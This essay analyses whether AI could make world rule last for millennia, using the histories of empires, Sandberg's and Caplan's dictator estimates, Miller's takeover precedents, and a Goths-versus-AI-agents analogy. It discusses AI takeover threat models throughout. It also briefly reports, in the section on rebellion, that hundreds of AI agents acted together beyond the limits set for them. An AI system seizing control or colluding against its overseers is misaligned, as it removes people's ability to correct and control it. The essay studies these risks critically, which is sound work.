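The main evidence that AI could make lasting rule possible is *AGI and Lock-in*'s list of four past sources of instability. Finnveden and colleagues claim that a very long-lived institution would be *feasible* once AGI exists, and discuss only briefly whether anyone would build one. They also warn that the four sources overlap and that there may be others. Heather's explanation for the end of Roman rule in the West fits under foreign intervention and Goldsworthy's under internal rebellion, but Tainter's, the rising cost of complexity, has no obvious place on the list.

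Foreign intervention is the cause of decline that a world ruler would most clearly escape. Invasions ended Hitler's Reich and the Aztec empire, but outsiders can also change a state by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in the West were plainly richer and happier. They also cite Jared Diamond's account of Japan, which had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and persuaded the government to rearm. A world government would be free of both dangers even if human officials ran all of it, because the protection comes from unification, not AI.

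Both of these examples are more complicated than they look. The historian David Howell has shown that guns remained common in Japanese villages, where farmers used them against wild animals, so the fleet revived interest in military firearms rather than reintroducing guns to the country. Cortés had only a few hundred Spaniards when he marched on the Aztec capital. Most of his army consisted of native allies, some from peoples who paid tribute to the Aztecs and resented it. Without the Spaniards, that resentment would have remained, though nobody can know whether it would have ended the empire.

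Foreign states also correct mistakes, in ways such as those Bostrom lists: a badly run state may lose out to competitors, its people may emigrate, and better technology may arrive from abroad. He mentions these to explain why a bad singleton would be so dangerous, since its subjects would have none of them. Their absence could also endanger the ruler, because a mistake that neighbours would have punished early could become serious. From the late 1920s the Soviet government backed the biologist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and it treated failing crops as sabotage. His influence lasted until the 1960s, although geneticists abroad were showing that he was wrong. A world government might keep up such an error for much longer, though the Soviet state survived Lysenko.

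### Ageing, death and succession

Rulers die, and their successors may want something different. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, a set of excerpts from his work on totalitarianism, Caplan observes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's. He asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If it was an accident, future rulers could learn how to last. His answer turns on a dilemma:

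1. A totalitarian state keeps its character only if the founder's successors share his beliefs.
2. To keep up with rival states, it has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world.
3. What they see there weakens their belief in the system.
4. If the state isolates them instead, their belief survives but the state falls behind its rivals.

A world government would escape this dilemma, because it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind anyone. A ruler who never died would escape it too, by having no successors. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) put the chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand at 5%. He quoted the figure on Econlib (2008) and admitted that it involved guesswork. His estimate implies that such a government, if it emerged, would have at least a 5% chance of lasting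 that long, and a higher chance the less likely it was to emerge. On Arbesman's curve, an ordinary empire has a 1% chance.

Caplan has also said there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had not aged. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed when asked about this in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Sandberg had applied a Cox proportional hazards model to databases of political leaders. This model estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies a leader's yearly risk of losing power, without assuming how the underlying risk changes over time. He estimated that authoritarian leaders who did not age would rule for only four more years on average, on top of about twelve.

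His explanation is that ageing rarely removes a dictator. Relatively few die of natural causes, and most are removed by ambitious people in their own circle. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of his competitors, then later rises slowly, partly because of his age.

Sandberg gave these figures in conversation. In 2023, *AGI and Lock-in* still described the results as forthcoming, and they do not seem to have been published since, so outsiders cannot check which leaders he included or how uncertain the estimate is. If the estimate is right and the risk is roughly constant, a rise from 12 years to 16 means ageing accounts for about a quarter of a dictator's risk of losing power.

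An 80% chance of Stalin ruling from 1953 to 2018 implies a yearly risk of about 0.34% of his rule ending. A ruler with Sandberg's average reign of 16 years has a yearly risk of 6.25%, about 18 times higher, and would have less than a 2% chance of lasting those 65 years. Some of the gap between the two forecasts comes from comparing Stalin with an average dictator. By 1953 he had been in charge for about a quarter of a century and had killed most of his possible rivals, and in Sandberg's account such a ruler is safer than a newcomer. An average over all dictators cannot show whether a few of them would have ruled for centuries, and those few matter most to anyone worried about permanent AI rule.

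Other research suggests that a dictator's death changes less than one might hope. *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, finds that most leadership changes create opportunities for regime change, but a leader's death in office does not. At the time, 11 of the world's 55 dictators were at least 69, and the article predicted that the systems they had built would outlast them. This finding involves a selection effect, since dictators who die in office have usually built strong regimes, which would probably survive other shocks too.

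Caplan could accept this finding, because he is mainly interested in what a regime does. The Soviet and Chinese communist parties both stayed in power when their leaders died, but changed course. Caplan's examples are therefore relevant to the lock-in of values even if Sandberg is right about how long dictators rule.

It is less clear why successors are milder. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a discussion of the forbidden book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Caplan suggests that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking believers, so conditions stay bleak until the founding generation has died. Later leaders would then tend to be less extreme because the first were so unusual. But he also calls China "amazingly lucky" to have got Deng instead of another fanatic. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice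 without becoming much milder, despite having a far richer neighbour in the South. An AI system that copied the founder's goals exactly would remove whatever moderating effect succession has.

Dictators may also be getting better at staying in power. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders' average age has stayed at about 55. His possible explanations include medicine that keeps dictators alive for longer and better ways of avoiding removal. If the second is right, averages over past dictators overstate future dictators' risk of removal, with or without AI.

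Finnveden and colleagues add that an AI ruler with copies in many places would survive accidents and assassinations as well as old age. But by Sandberg's estimate, ending ageing would remove only a modest part of the danger to a ruler. Most of it came from rulers' own colleagues, so the argument depends much more on whether an AI ruler's agents would be loyal.

### New technology and new values

Values can change even if rulers don't die, because new technology may favour different values. Finnveden and colleagues note that farming brought larger groups of people together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. They also note that the printing press helped spread Protestantism.

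They expect AI to end such changes, for two reasons. Once a civilisation has invented every major technology, there will be no new ones to upset it. Long before then, one coalition might be so dominant that no invention could help a weaker group with different values overpower it. Farmers could displace hunter-gatherers because the two started roughly equal, but a ruler with almost all the world's machines would start far ahead of everyone else.

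The second reason is more convincing for farming than for printing. Printed books also changed the minds of people who already held power, including several German princes who became Protestants and made their territories Protestant too. A coalition's dominance doesn't stop its own members from changing their minds, as also happened when Rome became Christian.

An AI ruler could change its own mind too, because it would have to keep learning about the world. Finnveden and colleagues discuss this separately from their four historical causes. Humans seem to store their values in a mixture of habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and they accept that AI systems might do the same. Among the safeguards they propose are:

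- For important decisions, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know.
- Because the choice of facts could influence the answer, it could brief several copies in different ways and let them debate.
- It could frequently reset systems that do routine work, and have other systems supervise those that need a long memory.
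- It could take a majority vote among many copies with slightly different backgrounds.

Voting is very effective against random errors. If each copy has a 10% chance of judging wrongly, and the errors are independent, the majority of eleven copies will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if all the copies misunderstand a new situation in the same way, adding more copies won't correct the vote. Copies of one system have far more in common than the members of the Roman Senate did, so their mistakes are more likely to be shared than independent.

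As a last resort, the institution could avoid anything that might change its values, even if this meant halting philosophy, technology and social progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth because it could stagnate. Stagnation would remove many sources of change, but it would also make the ruler slower to respond to unforeseen dangers. Finnveden and colleagues mention that a stagnant civilisation might fail to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

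### Rebellion from within

Finnveden and colleagues distinguish between rebellions that succeed because the ruler's own forces join in or stand aside, and rebellions that would succeed even if those forces stayed loyal. In 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. An AI ruler could avoid such betrayals by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that share its goals. It could withstand other rebellions by being much stronger than its subjects. If AI systems far outnumbered people, they could easily watch everyone.

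The Ottomans also tried to prevent betrayal by creating soldiers with no loyalties of their own. They took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam, trained them in barracks and made them the sultan's personal slaves. These infantrymen, the janissaries, served well for generations. But because they had no other attachments, they became loyal to one another. In 1622 they killed the sultan Osman II, who had wanted to reduce their power. Copies of one AI system could have an even stronger common interest, which would help the ruler only while it matched the ruler's own. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that several hundred AI agents had acted together outside the limits set for them.

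A sultan cannot stop his soldiers from caring about their pay, families and ambitions, whereas designers might be able to choose what an AI system wants and test it in many simulated situations. This is an advantage if the tests work. Finnveden and colleagues regard their claims about storing information and resisting disruption as solid, but they are less certain that AI systems can be given the right goals and will keep them. They know of no strong objection to total stability, but they admit that they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

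### How much the removal of causes would help

Suppose an AI ruler escaped most of the causes that ended empires. Arbesman's average imperial lifespan of 220 years corresponds to a 1 in 220 chance of ending each year. If the ruler removed a share *r* of that risk, its average duration would be 220 / (1 − *r*) years. The table shows the results.

| Share of the hazard removed | Average duration | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
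|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,200 years | 1% | Practically none |
| 99% | 22,000 years | 63% | Practically none |
| 99.9% | 220,000 years | 96% | 1% |
| 99.978% | 1,000,000 years | 99% | 37% |

A ruler that avoided nine tenths of the danger would last on average about as long as China's empire did from the Qin to the Qing, which is far short of lock-in. To last a million years on average, it would have to avoid all but about 0.02% of the danger.

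Removing the four listed causes of collapse would leave any unlisted causes in place. Suppose, with invented figures, that foreign intervention made up 40% of the hazard, rebellion 30%, ageing and death 15%, and new technology 10%. An AI ruler that removed all four would still face the remaining 5%, and would last only 4,400 years on average.

No study of empires could show that the remaining risk from other causes is small enough. If historians examined all 324 states that Scheffer's team took from Kemp's database and found that each ended from one of the four causes, other causes could still account for up to about 0.9% of endings at 95% confidence, because 324 cases are too few to rule out anything rarer. At that rate, rule would last only about 24,000 years on average. Ruling out other causes down to 0.022% would take more than 13,000 states, and the historical record probably doesn't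 contain many more than that.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions that may be wrong.

- **The hazard is constant.** If it rises with age, as Scheffer's team found, a long life is less likely than the table suggests.
- **The causes add up.** If a state faced several dangers that could each have ended it, removing one often only delays the end until another strikes.
- **AI adds no new dangers.** A flaw in every copy of a system, for example, would have no counterpart in the list of empires.
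- **A year means the same thing.** AI systems could think much faster than people, and Finnveden and colleagues expect this to speed up wars and shifts of power. If political events happened ten times as fast, a hazard of 1/220 would become 1/22, and removing 90% of it would only bring the average back to 220 years.

Finnveden and colleagues would probably reply that forecasters should judge an AI institution's remaining risks from its design rather than from the history of empires. Digital information can be copied exactly and error correction can keep it intact, so only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy an institution with copies everywhere. If each of five sites had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, and the survivors always rebuilt any lost sites before the next year, the chance of losing all five in the same year would be one in ten billion.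 Sandberg similarly said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that backup civilisations are probably the best protection against bad luck.

They also point out that a ruler need not be stable from the start. It could invest enough to last a few decades and use that time to learn how to last for centuries. Suppose a ruler starts with Arbesman's hazard and halves it every hundred years. All its future hazards then sum to only about 0.91, which gives it a 40% chance of never falling. The table above would be a very poor guide to how long such a ruler would last.

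This reply is right that the average rate at which empires collapsed does not give the rate for an AI institution. That rate could be far lower, or far higher if the institution's goals went wrong early on. But if empires are a poor guide, knowing what ended them is not much use either, and the claim that AI rule could last depends on engineering that nobody has tried at this scale. Spreading a system across five sites protects it from earthquakes because an earthquake does not strike all five at once. A design flaw shared by all five would affect them together, and an attacker who had learned how the system worked might do the same. No past state is known to have halved its risk of collapse every century.

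### Conquests and mutinies in Miller's catalogue

The economist James Miller uses history to argue that a powerful AI system could take control and keep it. His *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) sorts the dangers of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, into thirteen kinds and gives historical precedents for each. These include conquests by Cortés, Pizarro, the Normans and the Manchus, and political takeovers such as the Bolshevik revolution. Miller argues that the stronger party in such cases often builds a system that the weaker party cannot undo.

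Many of the victors he lists later lost control. The table gives some of his examples with the dates of their rule.

| Precedent | Took control | Lost control | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards in Mexico | 1521 | 1821 | 300 |
| Manchus in China | 1644 | 1912 | 268 |
| East India Company in Bengal | 1765 | 1858 | 93 |
| Bolsheviks in Russia | 1917 | 1991 | 74 |
| Bismarck's German Empire | 1871 | 1918 | 47 |
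| Napoleon in France | 1799 | 1815 | 16 |

Miller used these cases mainly to argue that a small, well-organised group can seize a much larger society, and they support that claim. They are poor evidence that the group can then keep power forever, and several of them would fit equally well in an essay about how every empire falls.

His strongest example of a lasting takeover is British Australia, where settlers soon outnumbered Aboriginal peoples, who never regained control of most of the continent. In India and most of Africa, where the British remained a tiny minority, British rule ended. An AI system that could make unlimited copies of itself would be more like the settlers in Australia than the officials in India, which supports the view that AI rule could last. But the pattern comes from a handful of colonies, and the settlers who stayed in control also became independent of the government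 that had sent them.

Miller lists ten cases of hired forces turning on their employers. The list includes both successful and failed revolts, but no hired force that kept serving. Among the successes, the Mamluks, slave soldiers of the sultans of Egypt, seized the state in 1250, and Germanic mercenaries in Britain founded kingdoms there. Among the failures, the Wagner Group's march on Moscow in 2023 ended within a day, and Carthage defeated its mutinous mercenaries after several years of war.

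Hired forces that served loyally are easy to find. The Varangian Guard, largely Scandinavians and later Englishmen, protected the Byzantine emperors for some three centuries. Swiss soldiers have guarded the popes since 1506, Gurkhas from Nepal have served in the British army since 1815, and barbarian soldiers fought for Rome for centuries. Steady service makes a duller story than mutiny, and because the essay's list was chosen by outcome, it cannot show how often hired forces rebel. A commenter on LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, raised the same objection, writing that most governments are not controlled by their own soldiers and that an argument from failures should explain why the usual defences would not work against AI. Someone replied, agreeing that the essay would have been stronger with examples of successful defences.

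Another problem with collecting vivid stories is that people repeat the ones that neatly make a point, whether or not they are true. One of Miller's examples is a Soviet factory that met its quota in tons by making a few enormous, useless nails. Another commenter traced the story to a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. The commenters did find a real case of similar folly, in which officials in the Ryazan region slaughtered most of its cattle to meet a meat target. One false example does little harm to an argument that has so many.

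Miller wants to show that fears about AI match things that have already happened, and he does not claim to estimate probabilities. A few well-chosen cases can show such a match, but they are not enough for a forecast. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argues that stories convey risks well but predict the future badly, because they are too specific to be probable and their chains of causes are too simple. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) instead collects reference classes, which are sets of past cases that can supply a rate. He concedes that superhuman AGI is in a real sense unprecedented, so the choice of class remains open to dispute, but a class at least includes the cases in which nothing went wrong.

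Some of Miller's evidence also weakens the case for lasting AI rule. If hired forces tend to turn on their employers, an AI ruler that relied on millions of other AI systems would face the same danger. His last group of precedents is about institutions that drifted from their founders' values. Mary I restored the Catholic faith that her father, Henry VIII, had broken with. The Franciscans began with a vow of radical poverty and within a few generations had property and political influence. Puritans founded Harvard in 1636 to train ministers, and it is now rich, secular and devoted mostly to other things. Miller presents these as warnings that an AI system might drift from what its makers wanted. An AI ruler could also drift from its own original goals, so its rule might last for centuries without locking in any particular set of values.

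## How much the record of empires should change a forecast

Both sides treat the fate of past empires as strong evidence about AI rule. A rough way to check this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Evidence that is about equally probable under both should barely change a forecast, however impressive it looks.

### What the end of every empire is worth

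Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that lasting AI rule, meaning rule for at least tens of thousands of years, is feasible. The forecaster then considers that every past empire has ended, leaving aside the few existing states that some people would call empires.

If lasting AI rule is not feasible, this fact is no surprise. A ruler that could not last even with AI could not have lasted without it, so the probability that every empire would end is 1. But the fact is hardly more surprising if lasting AI rule is feasible, because no empire had AI. A probability of 0.95 leaves a 5% chance that some emperor would have found a way to last without it. The calculation then has three steps:

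1. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 1, or 0.95.
2. Even odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying them by the ratio gives 0.95 to 1.
3. As a probability, that is 0.95 / 1.95, or about 49%.

So the failure of every empire in history lowers the forecast by about one percentage point. A single empire that had lasted without AI would have raised it to 100% by showing that lasting rule is possible. But on these figures there was only a 2.5% chance of finding such an empire, so we learn little from not finding one.

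The forecast moves further if the mechanism that broke the empires would also affect an AI ruler. Lasting AI rule is then feasible only if a ruler can overcome that mechanism, which every emperor also had to do. Suppose that, if it can be overcome, there was an even chance that at least one emperor would have done so. The probability that they all failed is then 0.5, the odds that lasting AI rule is feasible become 0.5 to 1, and the forecast falls to 33%.

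The number of empires matters much less than whether the mechanism is shared. The table assumes that if the mechanism can be overcome at all, each empire had a 1% chance of doing so. The rows use the number of past states in three lists, from Arbesman, Ciliberti and Scheffer's team. Each entry is the resulting probability that lasting AI rule is feasible, starting from 50%.

| Empires that all ended | 10% chance that an AI ruler shares the mechanism | 50% chance | Certain to share it |
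|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 49% | 45% | 40% |
| 168 | 48% | 37% | 16% |
| 324 | 47% | 34% | 4% |

If there is only a 10% chance that the mechanism is shared, the forecast cannot fall below about 47%, even with a million fallen empires. The low figures for a mechanism that is certainly shared are also somewhat too low, because the calculation treats the empires as independent, and Bennett's simulation suggests that many of their fates were connected.

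The same arithmetic limits the argument from causes. Proof that an AI ruler would have none of the weaknesses of empires would raise the probability from 0.95 to 1 and return the forecast to 50%. The forecast would not rise above 50%, because the proof only removes evidence against lasting AI rule. Evidence for lasting AI rule would have to come from elsewhere, such as tests of AI systems.

Forecasters can also easily count the history twice. Most people who put the chance at 50% already knew that Rome fell. If they took this into account when they chose 50%, they should not lower the figure again for the same reason.

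### The reference-class problem

The calculation assumes that empires are the right cases to compare with an AI ruler. Comparison with similar cases can work very well. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school course on decision-making, which its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

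Nobody has a comparable list of AI rulers, so a forecaster has to choose a broader class, and different classes give different answers. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In the nineteenth century the logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, but that nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so he cannot decide from the figures alone whether to go.

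An AI ruler belongs to many classes too. Sandberg's estimate gives it an average of about twelve years in power if it is a dictator, and Arbesman's gives it about 220 if it is an empire. Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares people under a superintelligence to other animals under people. Human dominance over other large animals has lasted for thousands of years, and no other species seems likely to end it.

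The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised basing a probability on the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The narrowest class that fits an AI ruler is rulers of the whole world, and it is empty. The next narrowest is large empires, all of which had neighbours. In the published dialogue between Ward-Perkins and Heather, Heather generalises from the Germanic peoples, who grew stronger beside Rome, to a rule like Newton's third law, that every empire provokes an opposite reaction from its neighbours. If that is what usually ended empires, we can learn almost nothing from their lifespans about a ruler with no neighbours.

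Neighbours cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a state can break up without a strong enemy. Egypt's Old Kingdom did so around 2180 BC, after about five centuries, when no foreign power was strong enough to conquer it. Historians usually blame provincial governors who had made their posts hereditary, a run of low Nile floods, or both. One case is not enough to estimate how common such collapses are.

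The fact that nobody has ever ruled the world doesn't show that nobody ever will. World rule was technically impossible for most of recorded history, so the failure of emperors in that period to achieve it is no evidence about what a modern government could do. Apart from the Norse, no government in Europe, Asia or Africa knew that the Americas existed before 1492, and no telegraph message crossed the Atlantic until 1858.

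A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much a forecast depends on which years count as attempts to rule the world. If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it happens next year at 1 / (*n* + 2). Counting 5,000 years of states gives a 2% chance that someone will rule the world within the next century. Counting only the 80 years since the invention of nuclear weapons gives 55%. Neither figure is reliable, because the rule ignores everything except the number of years. Even the 80 years include few real opportunities. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to use them to rule the world.

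### The dispute over the "outside view"

Kahneman called judging a project by similar past ones the "outside view", and judging it by its own details the "inside view". The terms became popular among people who forecast AI. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complained that people now used "outside view" for many other things, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved a reference class of similar cases, and thought the name gave the other methods a good reputation they didn't deserve. He asked forecasters to stop using both terms and say which method they meant.

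Someone once told Kokotajlo that because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, meaning a rapid rise to very powerful AI, any forecast of one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to study. The same answer applies to the claim that we must rely on empires because there have been no AI rulers.

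A reviewer on LessWrong replied that misuse is a weak reason to abandon a word, and that the slogan had tended to make conversations worse. The reviewer preferred the milder advice to stop and consider whether a more specific term would do. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his stronger version. Another reader kept using both terms, "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either was more scientific. In that sense, the argument from precedent is an outside view and the argument from causes is an inside view.

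The likelihood calculation favours using both the record of fallen empires and a mechanism that explains their fall. The record has little weight unless an AI ruler would share the mechanism, and the mechanism needs historical cases in which it operated.

### Rome and its Gothic soldiers

The most plausible shared mechanism is that rulers depend on armed agents who may stop obeying, which can happen even without foreign rivals. Rome's dealings with the Goths are often cited as an example.

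In 376 two groups of Goths came to the Danube and asked for asylum in the Roman empire. The emperor Valens admitted one group and failed to keep out the other, and in 378 the Goths killed him at Adrianople. His successor Theodosius could not defeat them either, and his generals made peace in October 382. The Goths received land inside the empire and in return supplied soldiers as federates (*foederati*), or treaty allies. They fought for Theodosius in two civil wars. In 395 Alaric, who later sacked Rome, led a revolt. By the 470s the Visigoths had turned their settlement of 418 in south-western Gaul into an independent kingdom that reached from the Loire to the Straits of Gibraltar.

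One reading is that the centre lost control of its parts. Heather, in *Visigoths and the fall of Rome*, argues that the emperors made three treaties with the Visigoths, around 382, 397 and 418, each after a war they had failed to win, and that the terms grew more generous each time. He allows that in 418 the government also wanted the Goths to fight other invaders, but he thinks they would not have been worth hiring if they had not first been strong enough to survive. He counts only three boatloads of Anglo-Saxons as genuinely invited among the outsiders, possibly more than 100,000 people, who entered the empire between about 375 and 420.

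The other reading is that a hired power took over from its employer. Theodosius badly needed soldiers, and *Theodosius and the Goths* (Errington 1996) counts four laws on recruitment between January 380 and May 382. According to *The Final Test of the Empire*, an article on Adrianople, the government recruited more barbarian auxiliaries after the treaty, which changed how it ran and paid for its army. In 408, after the western government executed its commander Stilicho, many of its barbarian soldiers joined Alaric. In 476 the army in Italy overthrew the last western emperor in a dispute over pay.

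*Precedents for the Unprecedented* includes the Saxons in Britain among its examples of hired forces, but not the Goths. In Miller's account, British rulers settled the Saxons on good land so they would fight off raiders. When payments faltered, the Saxons demanded more land and supplies, and then revolted.

Two explanations of Rome's fall support opposite forecasts. If Rome fell because it could not subdue an armed people inside its borders, an AI ruler that had already disarmed everyone would be fairly safe. But if Rome fell because it came to depend on soldiers with aims of their own, an AI ruler that acted through millions of AI agents might be in great danger.

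The historians disagree about several facts that matter here, including what happened in 382. A chronicle recorded that the whole Gothic nation had surrendered with its king, and the orator Themistius told the senators of Constantinople that the peace was a victory. Errington notes that Themistius argued unusually hard, and infers that he expected opposition to a recent change of policy. Two years earlier Themistius had still spoken of driving the Goths back to the Danube. Michael Kulikowski has argued that there was no formal treaty, though Heather calls the evidence for one overwhelming. The label is also uncertain, because the writers who classed Rome's earlier agreements with the Goths as this kind of treaty, Jordanes and Procopius, lived in the sixth century.

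Historians also dispute who followed Alaric. Kulikowski and Guy Halsall deny that he led the Goths of 376 in a revolt against the terms of 382. Kulikowski's article is titled *Nation versus Army*, and if Alaric's men were mainly an army, their revolt looks more like a mutiny. If Heather is right that they were the survivors of 376, it looks more like a war with a people Rome had never subdued.

Historians also disagree about how much choice the Romans had. *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* traces Goffart's premise that Roman officials directed the settlements back to Ernst Theodor Gaupp in 1844. Some historians add that provincial landowners preferred an alliance with a nearby king to paying heavy taxes to a distant emperor. Heather replies that the landowners would have lost everything if they had refused. He gives the example of Sidonius Apollinaris, a Gallic aristocrat who worked with the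 Visigothic kings while they still accepted the empire. When King Euric began conquering land for himself, Sidonius resisted but ended up sending him a flattering poem.

Both readings may be partly right. The army of 476 revolted over pay, and on Heather's account the government was short of money because it had lost its provinces. Hiring Goths was also not always fatal. In 400 Gainas, a Gothic general serving the eastern empire, took control of Constantinople, but he lost it within months and the empire survived.

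### What scholars have found about analogies

The story of the Goths is a single case, and Kokotajlo says an analogy is like a reference class "but with lower standards". Decision-makers use analogies anyway, and some scholars have studied how well they use them.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examines the American decisions to fight in Vietnam. He defines a historical analogy as an inference that two events alike in one respect may be alike in another. Analogies help officials define a situation, judge what is at stake and choose a response. They also help officials judge how likely each option is to succeed, whether it is right and how dangerous it is. Khong uses declassified documents and interviews to argue that history shaped the officials' choices, although sceptics suspected that officials used it only to justify what they had already decided.

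The most influential analogy was the Korean War. It suggested that the United States could stop a communist attack by sending troops, but that too much force might bring in China, as it had in 1950. Khong thinks this risk helps to explain why President Johnson increased the bombing gradually. George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government, United Nations backing and an open invasion to repel, while South Vietnam had none of these, but he did not persuade his colleagues. Khong found that officials tended to choose analogies for their surface resemblance, or because they remembered the events vividly, and then to keep them when someone pointed out the differences.

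Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials at Harvard, offered remedies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). One of their cases began in 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu. Officials thought of the influenza of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. No epidemic came, and after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, the government stopped the programme because some of them had developed a rare paralysis.

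Neustadt and May's advice includes these steps:

1. Separate what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what people merely presume.
2. List the likenesses and the differences before relying on a comparison.
3. Find out the history of the issue itself.
4. Ask what new facts, by what date, would change a presumption. Neustadt and May named this after Russell Alexander, a doctor who had asked during the discussions in 1976 what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it.
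5. Ask how much of one's own money one would bet on the presumption.

This advice is sensible, but Khong's evidence suggests it is hard to follow. Ball had in effect carried out the second step for Korea, but it made little difference. People who argue about AI rule have a similar problem with Rome, which comes to mind before less famous empires that may be more relevant.

### One claim tested from start to finish

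One claim is that an AI ruler would lose power to the AI agents that carry out its orders, as the western emperors lost power to the Goths they had hired.

Nobody has built an AI ruler, computers can copy software exactly, and designers cannot yet reliably check what a complex AI system is trying to do. It is unclear whether copies of one system would keep the same goals through years of different work. The claim assumes that the agents would come to want something the ruler did not, and that they could act together to get it.

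The table compares the Goths with the agents.

| | Goths after 382 | Agents of an AI ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Why the ruler needs them | To fight usurpers and invaders | To enforce its orders and run its economy |
| Where they come from | Outside the empire, already armed | The ruler makes them |
| What they want at first | Land, food and safety for their families | Whatever their training has given them |
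| Whom else they could serve | Rival emperors and generals | Nobody, if the ruler has no rivals |
| How the ruler could replace them | By raising another army | By starting new copies, if it still controls the computers |

The only clear likeness between the Goths and an AI ruler's agents is that the ruler needs them. Most of the differences favour the AI ruler, but one does not. The Goths were only part of the Roman army, so an emperor could send other troops against them. If every AI agent were a copy with the same flaw, the ruler might have no other agents to send.

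The comparison is weaker still on Heather's account, in which the Goths had won their independence in battle before Rome hired them. Their counterpart would be a rival AI system that the ruler employed after failing to defeat it. That could happen before the ruler's control was complete, but the claim is not about that case. The comparison is closer on Kulikowski and Halsall's account, in which Alaric's men were soldiers of the empire who turned against it.

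Khong's findings are a reason to try a competing analogy. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses cancer as an example of a part that seizes resources from the whole. A body's cells start as copies with the same genes, so they resemble the agents more than the Goths do. Most serve the body for decades, but occasionally one escapes control and multiplies, and cancer causes about one in six human deaths. It arises mainly from copying errors. A ruler that copied its software exactly could avoid those, but its agents might still change by learning.

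Researchers could answer Alexander's question by extending the test of Tivy's claim about factions so that the copies do different work. If the copies often favoured their own group over their instructions, the comparison with the Goths would be much stronger. A good result would lower the estimated risk only slowly. If researchers simulated 1,000 years of such an administration and saw no takeover, the yearly risk could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the ruler would last about 330 years on average, roughly Kemp's average for past states.

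After these tests, a forecaster might put the chance that an AI ruler would share the emperors' weakness at 30%. Suppose again that, if the weakness could be overcome at all, there was an even chance that some emperor would have done so. If lasting AI rule is feasible, the probability that every empire would still have ended is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. This lowers the forecast that lasting AI rule is feasible from 50% to 46%. The forecast would fall to 41% if the chance of a shared weakness were 60%, and to just under 9% if that chance were 30% but the starting forecast were 10%.
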